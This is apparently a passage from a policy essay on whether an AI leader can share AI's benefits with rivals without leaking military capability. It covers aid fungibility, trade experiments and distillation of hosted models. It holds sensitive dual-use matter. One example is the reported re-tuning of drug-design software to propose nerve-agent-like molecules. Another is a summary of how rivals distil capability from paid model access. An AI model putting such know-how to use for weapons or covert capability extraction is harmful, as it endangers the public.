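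Iraq made about six times as much from smuggling oil as it did from bribes. A 2004 CIA investigation, cited by the Council on Foreign Relations, put its smuggling income at $10.9 billion. As with North Korea's heavy fuel oil, the larger danger lay outside the arrangement. Even so, inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons after the invasion. Volcker's inquiry credited the programme with helping to sustain the international effort to deny Iraq such weapons, since sanctions without food and medicine were losing support. Weapons inspections and the wider embargo also contributed, so the screening of goods was not solely responsible.

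### Vaccine doses and vaccine recipes

During the Covid-19 pandemic, rich countries and drug companies faced a choice between sharing products and sharing the methods for making them. COVAX, a scheme run by the World Health Organization (WHO) and other international health bodies, shared vaccine doses, which it bought or collected as donations for poorer countries. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but passed one billion only in January 2022, and it had delivered nearly two billion when it closed at the end of 2023.

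The worst interruption began in March 2021. COVAX depended heavily on the Serum Institute of India, which made the AstraZeneca vaccine under licence. As infections surged in India, the government kept the doses at home, and deliveries to COVAX resumed only in late November. The waiting countries could not make India ship them. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries also turned down more than 100 million donated doses, mainly because they were too close to expiry to use. A leader could honour a pledge on paper this way while giving away little of value.

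The same episode shows the value of sharing a production method. AstraZeneca had given the Serum Institute a licence and the technical help to use it, and by the end of 2021 the institute had made more than a billion doses. India could then decide who got them. A recipient that can make a product itself is protected if the original maker decides to stop supplying it, but the recipient's customers now depend on the recipient for their supply.

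Scientists in South Africa tried to reproduce a Covid-19 vaccine without its maker's help. In 2021 the WHO set up a centre to teach poorer countries to make mRNA vaccines, which carry genetic instructions for a harmless piece of a virus. Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech declined to share their processes. Afrigen, a small company in Cape Town, chose to copy Moderna's vaccine, partly because more information about it was public and Moderna had said it would not enforce its patents during the pandemic. Researchers elsewhere had already published the vaccine's genetic sequence, and academic scientists abroad gave advice.

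Afrigen had made a small laboratory batch of its mRNA vaccine by early 2022, well under a year after the project began. Turning it into a product was much slower. The company needed to wrap the fragile mRNA in tiny particles of fat, repeat this identically in large volumes, and satisfy regulators that every batch was safe. Demand for Covid vaccines collapsed before Afrigen had tested its vaccine in people, and the centre turned to other diseases, including tuberculosis.

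This fits the Defense Science Board's ranking fairly well. Outsiders could learn what the vaccine was from the product and the public record, and manufacturing know-how remained the obstacle. But Afrigen's progress shows that withholding help mostly delays a competent recipient rather than stopping it. Afrigen's staff can apply what they learned to other vaccines after the pandemic, which is why poorer countries wanted the method and why a cautious leader might hesitate to give it to a rival.

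### What a pill reveals

Most pills contain a small molecule, a compound with perhaps a few dozen atoms. Aspirin has 21. A chemist can dissolve the pill, separate the active ingredient and work out how its atoms are arranged with standard instruments. Often this isn't necessary, because companies disclose the structure in their patent applications. A generic drug maker still has to find an economical way to make the compound and press it into tablets that release it at the right rate, but this is routine.

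A biological drug is made by living cells and is much harder to copy. An antibody contains about 20,000 atoms, and cells attach sugars to it in patterns that vary with the cell line and the conditions in the tank, which can affect how well the drug works. A rival manufacturer can determine the antibody's amino acid sequence, but it has to develop its own cells and process and show that its version behaves like the original. Regulators call the result a biosimilar because nobody can guarantee an exact copy.

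A leader that wants recipients to keep returning for supplies is better served by sharing biological drugs than small-molecule ones. A recipient that fears being cut off would prefer small-molecule drugs, because a country with a competent chemical industry could go on making them after deliveries stopped. Sharing these drugs reduces the recipient's dependence without giving it AI or weapons.

Neither kind of drug contains the method used to discover it. One example is rentosertib, a pill for a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine, a drug developer, used one AI system to pick a protein called TNIK as the target and another to propose molecules that would block it. Its chemists made and tested fewer than 80 compounds before choosing one. In a trial of 71 patients in China, published in June 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres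 more air after twelve weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The drug was still experimental at that point. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, and a regulator would want a larger and longer trial before approving the drug.

Suppose a leader sent a recipient a supply of such pills. From the first pill, the recipient's chemists could identify the molecule and probably make it. They would also learn that blocking TNIK was worth trying, which could save them years on a competing drug. The Defense Science Board noted the same effect with exported machines, which help a buyer concentrate its research on approaches that work. But the chemists would not learn what data trained the AI, which candidates it rejected or how it ranked them, and more pills would teach them nothing further.

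A recipient of the design model could use it on further diseases, but also to do harm. In 2022 scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, reported that with little work they had changed their drug-design software to reward molecules that were likely to be toxic instead of penalising them. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and others that it predicted to be more poisonous. The scientists did not make any of them, and synthesising a nerve agent requires skill and controlled ingredients.

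The model would be less useful to a recipient that lacks the chemists, laboratories and hospitals to test its suggestions. A rival with a large drug industry would have these, and might have similar models too. Insilico does much of its research in China. Withholding a model protects a leader only to the extent that the model is better than what the recipient can build or buy.

### Medicines with military uses

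A few medical products help an army directly. Atropine treats some heart conditions and is also an antidote to nerve gas. Certain antibiotics treat both ordinary infections and anthrax. A government that planned to use nerve gas or anthrax as a weapon would want to stock these drugs for its own troops.

When the UN Security Council revised the Goods Review List for Iraq in December 2002, American officials feared that the country was ordering more atropine and antibiotics than its hospitals needed. Banning these medicines would have harmed patients. In *S/RES/1454 (2002)*, the Council instead told the Secretary-General to work out normal rates of consumption, so that larger orders would attract scrutiny. In such cases, the quantity ordered is a better basis for scrutiny than the product's name, although a government can still build up a stockpile slowly by saving part of each shipment.

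Vaccines are harder to ration in this way, because a single course can protect a soldier for years. But a vaccine would do little to help a state use the pathogen against the leader and its allies if they had already vaccinated their own people. A leader that had designed the vaccine could do this before sharing it, though it would have to immunise whole populations against a disease that might never appear. A vaccine against a disease that is already common, such as malaria, has little military value, and patients need it anyway.

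## Statistics: how much transferred money becomes military spending

Transferring money doesn't reveal any technology, but the recipient can spend it on almost anything, including missiles and chips. Economists have tried for decades to measure how much development aid ends up in military budgets, and their estimates are the closest thing to a measured leakage rate for cash.

### How a hospital grant can pay for an army

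Suppose a government spends $40 million a year on hospitals, and a donor gives it another $10 million for them. The government spends the whole grant on hospitals, as it promised, so an auditor who followed the donor's money would find nothing wrong. But it also cuts its own hospital budget to $32 million. Hospitals now get $42 million, and the government has $8 million to use elsewhere. If it gives $3 million of that to the army, 30 per cent of the grant's value has become military spending.

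Economists call aid fungible when the recipient can use it to replace its own spending and put the freed money to other uses. *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid* (Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu, 1998) models a fully fungible grant as equivalent to cash, provided the government still spends some of its own money on the same purpose. A donor that requires the government to keep up its earlier spending can't be sure of preventing this, because public revenue in developing countries changes so much from year to year that last year's budget is a poor guide to what the government would have spent without the grant.

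Substitution of this kind seems to be common. *Military Spending and Official Development Assistance in Recipient States* (Tian and Lopes da Silva, 2020) cites a University of Washington study in which governments cut their own health spending by between $0.43 and $1.14 for each dollar of health aid they received. Kaya (2009) estimated in a doctoral dissertation that almost 70 per cent of aid to 67 countries was fungible. These figures are at best upper limits on the share of aid that becomes military spending, because a government may use the freed money to build roads or cut taxes.

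### Separating the effect of aid from the effect of danger

Simply comparing aid with military spending can overstate or understate how much aid goes to the military. A country under threat may arm itself and also attract more aid from its allies, so aid appears to pay for weapons when the threat explains both. Or donors may cut aid to governments that arm, which would hide any aid that was diverted to the military.

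Feyzioglu and his co-authors studied cheap loans for particular sectors in 14 developing countries from 1971 to 1990. Governments diverted loans for farming, energy and education to other uses, but no type of loan had a statistically detectable effect on defence spending. To reduce reverse causation, the study used loan payments that donors had mostly fixed in advance and controlled for neighbours' military spending in the previous year. This is a fairly weak safeguard, since donors can also anticipate threats. The results are also imprecise. For transport loans, the estimated effect on defence spending was 36 cents per dollar, with a margin of error of about 49 cents either way, so the result is compatible with either no effect or a large one. By comparison, the same governments put about 11 cents of each extra dollar of their other spending into defence.

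The economist Paul Collier changed his mind about whether aid raises military spending. *War and military expenditure in developing countries and their consequences for development* (Collier, 2006) reported that it does not, and credited pressure from donors. *Unintended Consequences* (Collier and Hoeffler, 2007) used global data for 1960 to 1999 and concluded that aid does raise military spending and so fuels regional arms races.

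The new result came from an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes how much aid a country gets but has no other effect on its military budget. *The Security Challenge in Conflict-Prone Countries* (Collier, Chauvet and Hegre, 2009) explains that much aid depends on the donor's budget cycle and historic ties, neither of which reflects the recipient's present circumstances. Based on this part of aid alone, an estimated 11 per cent or so leaked into military spending. Governments typically spend 10 to 20 per cent of their revenue on the military, so the estimate is close to what one would expect if they treated aid like any other revenue.

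*The Uses and Abuses of Foreign Aid* (Kono and Montinola, 2013) found that aid raised military spending in autocracies but had no detectable effect in democracies, using data on 109 countries from 1960 to 2004. Kono and Montinola reasoned that a dictator would use aid to reward the army that keeps the regime in power, whereas voters in a democracy would object. One of their instrumental variables was how closely a recipient's foreign policy matched its donors'.

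Langlotz and Potrafke object to the instruments in both studies in *Does Development Aid Increase Military Expenditure?* (2019). A country close to a powerful donor may keep a small army because it expects the donor to protect it, so closeness affects military spending directly. Langlotz and Potrafke use the donors' domestic politics instead. Coalition governments tend to spend more on everything, including aid, because each party wants money for its own projects. When a donor's government becomes more divided, its regular recipients therefore get more aid for reasons that have little to do with their own wars.

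Using this method, Langlotz and Potrafke estimated that each dollar of aid raised military spending by 5 to 24 cents across 124 recipients from 1975 to 2012. But the result depended on Liberia, which spent about 30 per cent of its national income on its military in 1994, during a civil war. Without Liberia, the overall effect was no longer distinguishable from zero, though it remained in countries that depended heavily on aid and, less clearly, in countries at war. They found no reliable difference between democracies and autocracies, although they had reported some sign of one in an earlier version of the paper.

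Tian and Lopes da Silva, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), studied 93 aid recipients from 2008 to 2017. In low-income states, extra aid worth 1 per cent of government spending was associated with a rise of 0.09 percentage points in the military's share of that spending. In years of armed conflict, the rise was 0.22 points. Middle-income states showed no such pattern. These are correlations, and the researchers think war probably explains much of the link because it raises both aid and military budgets.

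A leakage rate of around 10 per cent is therefore believable for a poor government that is fighting or feels threatened, but there is little evidence that this rate applies generally. Published budgets can also hide leakage. After Britain tried to limit Uganda's military spending, it emerged that the Ugandan government had recorded some of it under education. All of these studies count only military spending. If a government used aid to buy chips for a civilian AI laboratory, the purchase would not appear in its military budget, so the true leakage rate for AI could be much higher.

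### From small aid flows to a very large transfer

In Langlotz and Potrafke's data, the aid a country received changed by an average of 0.1 per cent of its national income from one year to the next. A pledge large enough to influence a rival would be far bigger. China's economy produces roughly $20 trillion a year, so a transfer of 3 per cent of that would be $600 billion, or about 9 per cent of what its government spends. The upper-middle-income states in Tian and Lopes da Silva's sample, the group to which China belonged, received aid averaging 1.7 per cent of government spending.

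The share of such a transfer that becomes military spending could be lower than the aid studies imply. A poor government may want a larger army than it can pay for, and aid helps it pay. China can already tax and borrow enough for most of the weapons it wants. SIPRI estimates that China spends about 1.7 per cent of its national income on its military, and it might spend a similar share of a transfer.

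But leakage could also be higher. Collier thought donors could do something to hold military budgets down, and a great power would be unlikely to accept such pressure. A government in an AI race also has an unusually good use for extra money. The table applies several possible leakage rates to the $600 billion.

| Share that becomes military spending | Where the rate comes from | Amount per year |
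|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | China's military spending as a share of its national income | $10 billion |
| 5% | Langlotz and Potrafke's lowest estimate with Liberia included | $30 billion |
| 11% | Collier and colleagues | $66 billion |
| 24% | Langlotz and Potrafke's highest estimate with Liberia included | $144 billion |

If 11 per cent of the transfer went to the military, China's military spending, which SIPRI put at $314 billion in 2024, would rise by about a fifth. No donor has tried a transfer of this size, so the range in the table is a better guide than any one row.

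How much power a leaked dollar buys also depends on who receives it. In *The Power of Nations* (2018), the political scientist Michael Beckley argues that analysts exaggerate the strength of poor, populous countries by counting their total resources without deducting what they spend on feeding, policing and protecting their people. Nineteenth-century China had a larger economy than Britain for decades and still lost to it in war. Beckley roughly measures what is left over by multiplying a country's gross domestic product (GDP) by its GDP per person. He finds that this predicts the outcomes of wars and disputes involving great powers better than measures of total resources do.

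On this measure, a transfer of 3 per cent of GDP would raise the recipient's power by about 6 per cent, because the transfer increases both numbers. Each dollar would add about 13 times as much power to a country with $13,000 per person as to one with $1,000. This is a reason to be cautious about applying results from poor countries to a rich rival. But the measure may overstate a transfer's effect, because it uses income per person partly as a sign of efficiency, and a transfer doesn't make an army or a factory more efficient.

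### What the money could buy

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs was more than doubling each year and would pass $1 billion by 2027. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said a data centre that draws a gigawatt of power costs $50 billion to $60 billion. Early in 2026 Amazon said it expected to invest about $200 billion that year across its whole business.

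Even the amount in the lowest row of the table would pay for ten training runs at $1 billion each, and at 11 per cent the leaked money would buy a gigawatt data centre every year. The full $600 billion is three times Amazon's planned investment. These comparisons assume that someone will sell the recipient the chips.

Export controls are meant to prevent that. They work best in the short run, when a rival's own chip factories are already at full capacity and smugglers can supply only a limited number of chips, so extra money mostly raises the price of the chips available. In the 1950s, the Soviet bloc paid about $1.60 for a dollar's worth of Western goods. Even at that markup, $66 billion would buy what $41 billion buys on the open market, which is still a large amount of compute.

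Over several years, the recipient can use the money to build chip factories, hire engineers and rent compute in other countries. If the critical period for AI is as short as Amodei expects, a delay may be enough. But a pledge that pays out for decades would outlast any such period, and chip controls don't stop the recipient from spending the money on missiles or warships.

How much of a transfer becomes compute depends more on whether the recipient is short of money than on the price of a data centre. China could already afford several data centres, so extra money would add little to its AI programme while chips remain its bottleneck. A smaller state that is free to buy chips but short of money might spend a much larger share of a transfer on compute.

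### Payments that are harder to convert

A leader could try to reduce leakage by changing who receives the money or what form it takes. Dennis and colleagues mention cash transfers, shares in AI companies and a global development fund as ways to distribute AI's proceeds.

Paying citizens directly keeps the money out of the treasury at first. Split equally among 1.4 billion people, $600 billion comes to about $430 each. Suppose taxes take back a quarter of it and the government spends 5 per cent of its revenue on the military. The leakage rate is then 1.25 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if the treasury received all the money. Some of this tax would be hard to avoid because foreign money pays for imports and governments tax imports, as Collier and colleagues note. The government could also undo the arrangement by cutting pensions or raising other taxes by $430 a person. Citizens might notice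 and object, which gives the leader some protection, though probably less in an autocracy. The government would also have to allow the payments.

There is some evidence that aid is less likely to increase military spending when it bypasses the recipient government. Langlotz and Potrafke found that aid from countries such as France, Germany and Japan, which tend to work through recipient governments, raised military spending even when Liberia was excluded from the data. Aid from a group including the United States and Britain, which rely more on charities and other non-state bodies, did not. However, when they sorted donors by how much of their aid had actually bypassed governments, neither group's aid had a clear effect.

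Aid in kind can also stay outside the recipient's budget. Nicolas Van de Sijpe's *Is Foreign Aid Fungible?* (2013) separates on-budget from off-budget aid. Technical cooperation, such as foreign experts and training, is mostly off-budget, and it displaced little of governments' own spending on health and education. Because training transfers know-how, though, an AI leader could safely offer a rival courses in nursing but not in machine learning.

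Collier and colleagues suggest attaching a limit on military spending to aid for countries recovering from civil war. A donor would then need to watch only one part of the budget instead of tracing every dollar. They think catching tricks like Uganda's would still require outside scrutiny of the accounts. A rival would be very unlikely to open its military accounts to the leader, and the limit would not cover spending on civilian data centres.

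Shares in the leader's AI companies could pay dividends without giving the holder a vote, a board seat or access to technical information. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) comes close to this by proposing that AI companies promise now to donate part of their profits if these ever become extraordinarily large. The expected cost of this promise is low because any one company is unlikely to make such profits. A fund could pass the donations on to other countries, though a government might then forbid payments to a rival.

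The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes letting people anywhere buy shares in the companies that develop AI as capable as humans, under rules set by the host government. Foreigners would then have a stake in the leader's success and less reason to sabotage it. But they would have to pay the market price, which already reflects what investors expect AI to earn. A leader that wanted to include people who can't afford shares would have to give them shares for free.

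Dividends are cash, so once paid they can be diverted to military spending like any other cash transfer. If the recipient can sell the shares, it can also turn decades of future income into one large sum and spend that on chips, so the leader would want to restrict sales. In return, the recipient gets some security if its shares carry the same dividend as those held by the leader's own citizens, because the company then cannot cut the payment to foreigners without also cutting it for voters at home.

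That protection fails if the leader singles out foreign holders by nationality. In 2022 Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves after the invasion of Ukraine. A leader could freeze a rival's shares in the same way, which would stop the money just when the rival was most likely to spend it on weapons. A rival that knows this will value the shares at much less than the promised dividends.

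## Trade records and experiments: whether states and citizens will enrich a rival

Suppose a legislature is voting on a yearly shipment of AI-designed medicines to a rival. One member votes no because the rival's government will save money on drugs and spend it on missiles. Another votes no because the money for the shipment could go to hospitals at home. If the shipment contained only drugs that the rival would never have bought, the first member might vote yes, but the second would not. Separating consumption benefits from capability can reduce reluctance that comes from fear for security, but it can't do much about a simple preference for one's own side. It therefore matters which of the two makes states and citizens reluctant.

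### Allies and adversaries in the trade figures

If governments worry about what a rival will do with its profits, allies should trade more with each other than adversaries do. Gowa and Edward Mansfield tested this part of her theory in *Power Politics and International Trade* (1993), using data on trade among the great powers from 1905 to 1985. Allies traded substantially more than other pairs did, even after accounting for the size of each economy and the distance between countries, which explain much of who trades with whom. Alliances made more difference during the Cold War, when there were two great powers, than when there were several.

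The pattern fits the theory, but fear of a rival's army may not be the cause. Gowa and Mansfield later found, in *Alliances, Imperfect Markets, and Major-Power Trade* (2004), that alliances raised trade most in industries with large economies of scale. A company that builds a factory to serve one foreign market loses heavily if politics closes that market, so it may choose an allied country without government prompting. Long and Leeds, in *Trading for Security* (2006), studied European states before the Second World War and found that allies traded more than non-allies only if their treaties also promised economic cooperation. In these cases, trade may have been part of what states offered to win an ally. There has also been only one long period with two great powers, and their economic systems were so different that they would probably have traded little anyway.

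Trade also benefits both sides, whereas a sharing pledge benefits only the recipient once the race is over. A state that is willing to sell to a rival may still refuse to give it anything. The closest example of a dominant leader in these figures is the United States just after the Second World War, when it had the only atomic bombs and by far the largest economy. It gave away a great deal, including about $13 billion to western Europe under the Marshall Plan. But it wanted those countries to be strong enough to resist the Soviet Union, so its aid is a poor guide to how a leader would treat a rival.

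### Trade before and during wars

Some states have kept trading with countries they might soon have to fight. Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, examined British trade with Germany before the First World War and American trade with Japan before the Second. He concluded that relative gains matter little when there are several great powers, because alliances are then so fluid that cutting trade is unlikely to make a state safer. This is less reassuring for an AI race between one leader and one serious rival, where the leader has fewer other powers to worry about and a clearer reason to keep the rival weak.

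Liberman adds that a state has to consider whether economic conflict will make a threat worse. The United States eventually froze Japanese assets in July 1941, which soon stopped sales of the American oil that Japan depended on. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor as part of a campaign to seize oil and other resources in South-East Asia. A leader that cut off a dependent recipient could provoke a similar reaction, which gives it some reason to keep delivering. But a shortage of medicine would seldom put a government under as much pressure as a shortage of oil.

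Liberman also criticises earlier studies for failing to distinguish between policies meant to make a state safe and policies meant to make it rich. American policy towards Japan in the late 1980s shows why this matters. Mastanduno, in *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991), saw clear signs that the United States was trying to stop Japan from gaining more than America did. But Japan was a military ally, and Americans were more worried about losing industries to it than about an attack. A leader in AI with the same motive might resent a recipient's prosperity even if none of it could pay for weapons.

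Researchers disagree about how much trade between enemies survives once a war starts. *Sleeping with the Enemy* compared trade before, during and after wars for seven pairs of states since 1870, and found that in most cases war had no significant effect. The sample is small, and a test on a single pair can miss even a large fall in trade. Glick and Taylor's *Collateral Damage* (2010) used data on many more countries from 1870 to 1997. In their estimates, war destroyed most of the trade between enemies, which took years to recover.

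The book *Trade in War* explains why states ban trade with an enemy in some products and not others. According to its theory, a state should ban a product only if the enemy can quickly convert its gains from the trade into military strength and the state would lose little revenue by ending the trade. If conversion is slow, the enemy can't use its gains on the battlefield in the current war. If the revenue is large, the state needs it for its own long-term security and keeps trading even if the enemy benefits quickly.

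A gift earns no revenue, so by this reasoning the decision to pledge one to a rival would depend entirely on conversion time. Most medicines would pass this test, but model weights would fail because a recipient with enough chips could run the model almost at once. But the theory is about wars that governments expect to end. In a rivalry that lasts for decades, the recipient has time to convert even slow gains, such as a healthier workforce, so the leader would have less reason to treat them as harmless.

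### What Americans think of a partner's gain

Trade records show what happened but not why, whereas an experimenter can change one feature of a deal and see whether opinions change. Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, asked 2,350 Americans from a nationally representative panel to judge a trade policy. Each person read one of three versions, chosen at random: the United States gained jobs and its trading partner lost them, the partner gained jobs and the United States lost them, or both gained.

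Average support was 69 per cent higher when the United States gained. Only 22 per cent supported the most lopsided version, in which one American would lose a job and 1,000 people abroad would get one. Mutz and Kim call this preference compatriotism. It was much stronger among people who thought Americans superior to others, but even those who rejected that idea showed it.

They also tested whether people want their country to get ahead. When the United States gained, average support was almost the same whether the partner gained or lost. But people who scored above the median on a scale measuring approval of hierarchy between groups preferred the partner to lose, while those below it preferred both countries to gain. The half of the sample who had earlier described trade as helping one country and hurting the other also preferred the partner to lose.

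Neither preference looks much like fear for security. The experiment varied jobs, not military danger, and a few hundred jobs abroad would not threaten the United States. The wish to get ahead may also rest partly on a mistake, because people thought the United States gained less when its partner gained too, although the American gain was the same.

A sharing pledge most resembles the version of the experiment in which the partner gains and the United States loses, which is discouraging for the pledge. But in that version a particular American loses a job, whereas a leading country made rich by AI might be able to pay for its gifts without anyone at home losing much. One respondent wrote that Americans should consider policies that help other countries once nobody at home was unemployed, homeless or hungry. If many people think this way, abundance would weaken compatriotism, as long as the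 wealth reached ordinary citizens and AI had not put many of them out of work.

### Which country gains, and how much

If people oppose another country's gains because they fear for their security, their opposition should depend on which country it is. Rousseau (2002), in *Motivations for Choice*, asked students at four American universities, and separately the public in Virginia, about a trade agreement that would bring the United States small gains and another country major ones. People were more willing to support an agreement with Russia or Canada than one with China or Japan. Fear of attack explains this ranking poorly, because Russia had thousands of nuclear weapons and Japan was an ally. Worry about economic competition fits better. Rousseau also found that many people used some other rule, such as preferring equal shares, and that the same person might care about relative gains when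 both countries were gaining but ignore them when both were losing.

Herrmann, Tetlock and Diascro found more signs of security fears in *How Americans Think About Trade* (2001). They varied how wealthy the trading partner was, whether it was an ally or an enemy, and how the gains were divided. Support for restricting trade was highest when the United States did worse than a rich, hostile partner.

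In August 2018, during the US-China trade war, Yeung and Quek surveyed 1,733 Americans online for *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War* (2022). Some read about a plan to lift import limits, which would benefit both countries' citizens. Others read about a plan to impose limits, which would help Americans and hurt the partner's citizens. Half of each group also read that the partner's citizens would gain or lose significantly more than Americans would gain. The table gives average support on a scale from 0 to 6.

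| Plan | Partner | Support without the extra information | Support with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift limits: both sides gain | China | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Lift limits: both sides gain | Unnamed country | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Impose limits: the partner loses | China | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Impose limits: the partner loses | Unnamed country | 3.4 | 2.6 |

Americans supported a deal less when China would gain more from it than the United States, but their average support stayed above the midpoint of the scale. Support fell less when the country gaining more was unnamed, and that fall could be due to chance. The difference between the two falls was about 0.4 points, but the published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.5 points, so it could also be due to chance. Even if the difference is real, it may not measure only security fear, because Americans had other reasons to resent a Chinese gain in the middle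 of a trade war.

People liked the plan to impose limits less when the partner lost more, even when the partner was China. Realists would not expect this, because people who simply wanted their country to get further ahead should have liked the plan more. Many explained in their own words that they did not want to make other people suffer. Some voters might object for the same reason if their government stopped sending medicine that foreign patients relied on, which would give the government slightly more reason to keep its pledge.

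These answers are about import limits, and people might judge a transfer of AI technology to China quite differently. They also come from citizens, who had nothing at stake when they answered. A government has intelligence reports and military advisers, and may fear a rival's growth when the public does not. Public opinion still matters to a sharing pledge in a democracy, because a later government that wants to spend the money at home can break the pledge more easily if voters agree.

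### A cost that remains when nothing leaks

The earlier illustration of the largest credible pledge can include a dislike of the recipient's gain. Compatriotism is already part of c, the cost the leader feels for each unit it gives away. The wish to stay ahead needs a new term. Let r be the loss the leader feels for each unit the recipient gains, even when the gain is harmless. The largest credible pledge becomes

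K/(c + LD + r)

As before, K is the cost of breaking the pledge, L is the leakage rate and D is the security loss per unit leaked. With K at 10, no leakage and an invented r of 0.1, the poorer leader (c = 0.1) can credibly pledge 50 units instead of 100, and the leader enriched by AI (c = 0.01) can pledge 91 instead of 1,000. A leakage rate of 2 per cent with no dislike gives the same amounts. The leader can reduce leakage by choosing a different gift, but the dislike applies equally to missiles and malaria tablets, and may even be stronger for a gift that makes the recipient's citizens visibly better off.

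Mutz and Kim's averages suggest that r is close to zero for the American public as a whole, because people who resent a partner's gain roughly balance those who welcome it. A government that depends on the votes of people who resent the gain would act as if r were higher. Separation would help such a government less than it would help one that worried only about the rival's army.

### A laboratory game in which power shifts

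In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) paid people according to how they bargained in a game based on a model by Fearon, unlike surveys, which measure what people say they would approve of. In each round, one player proposes how to divide a prize between the two of them, and the other accepts or fights. Fighting costs both players and gives the winner the whole prize from then on. Both know that the proposer's chance of winning a fight is low in the first round and higher in all later ones. After each round, the game continues with a fixed probability.

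An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose the prize is $10 a round, a fight costs each player $5, and the first player's chance of winning a fight rises from 30 to 70 per cent after the first round. If the game has an 80 per cent chance of continuing after each round, it lasts five rounds on average, so the prizes are worth $50 in total. If the second player fights at once, it can expect 70 per cent of that minus the cost of fighting, or $30. If it waits, its chance of winning drops to 30 per cent, and it can count on only $10 from the second round onwards, which is worth $8 after allowing for the chance that the game ends first. Even if the first player gave up the entire $10 in the opening round, the second would have only $18. It therefore fights, although both would do better if the first player could commit to sharing later.

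If the chance of continuing is 50 per cent, the stream is worth only $20. Fighting at once then brings the second player $9. Accepting the first round's $10 and waiting brings $10.50, so the first player can make an acceptable offer. In general, with p₁ and p₂ as the first player's chance of winning before and after the shift, δ as the probability of another round and C as the second player's cost of fighting (as a share of one round's prize), no offer can prevent a fight if

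δp₂ − p₁ > C(1−δ)²

When Tingley raised the probability of another round, costly breakdowns became more common, as the model predicts. The effect was stronger after people had played for a while, which suggests they were learning the incentives, not just making mistakes. McBride and Skaperdas (2009) independently found a similar effect with a different game. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, people usually cooperate more when they expect to meet again.

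In a sharing pledge, the game's second player could be a rival that expects the leader to become too strong to be held to its promise, or the leader itself, if its gifts will make the recipient stronger. In either case, a longer relationship makes the promise harder to trust. However, Tingley's participants bargained for modest sums under rules that everyone understood, while governments have to guess the odds.

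The rules also made the shift in power unavoidable, whereas a leader deciding what to share can give things that leave the odds of winning roughly unchanged. An experiment closer to a sharing pledge would let one player choose between a gift that improves the other's chance of winning and an equally valuable gift that doesn't. If players still gave little when the gift was harmless, fear for their own security could not be the main reason.

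## Tests on AI models: how much capability passes through paid access

Access to a hosted AI model may not be the harmless gift that such an experiment would need. The leader keeps the weights and can end the service at any time, but the recipient can still train its own model on the answers (distillation) or use the hosted model for work that makes the recipient stronger, such as writing code for AI research.

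### Training one model on another's answers

In distillation, the copier sends a strong model (the teacher) many questions, stores the answers, and trains a weaker model (the student) on the question-answer pairs. Training adjusts the student's weights a little at a time, making the student more likely to give the teacher's answer to each question. The student is usually a capable model already, often one whose weights anyone can download.

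Companies also distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, gives the example of Google's fast Gemini Flash models. Toner is interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

A copier needs to buy each answer only once. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used those to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. If OpenAI had closed their account afterward, the researchers would still have had the examples, because revoking access to a hosted model doesn't take back what a user has already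 distilled from it.

### From copying style to copying skill

Early results suggested that distillation was weak. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained small open models on up to 150 million tokens (words or parts of words) of ChatGPT's conversations. In blind comparisons, people rated about 70 per cent of these models' answers at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the models did no better than before this training, and sometimes worse. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident tone and frequent use of lists, and the raters often missed their mistakes.

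Copying a single skill worked much better. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, an open model with 13 billion parameters scored 20 and ChatGPT scored 31. Training the open model on general conversations lowered its score to 15. Training it instead on about 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test raised its score to 27, which closed nearly two-thirds of the gap with ChatGPT.

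In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also describes smaller models that the company trained on R1's output. The training used about 800,000 samples, according to the survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). These models did better than small models that DeepSeek trained directly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The scores below come from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). AIME and MATH test competition mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

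| Model | Parameters used for each token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student scored within ten points of R1 on every test, even though R1 has 671 billion parameters, only some of which it uses at a time. The smallest student did well on MATH, but its GPQA score was less than nine points above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

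These students probably learned more than those of 2023 because they started from better models and trained on the teacher's reasoning as well as its conclusions. DeepSeek also owned the teacher and could use its full output. A company paying for access to a rival's model normally sees less, so these scores are closer to a copier's best case than to a typical result.

### What the copier still has to supply

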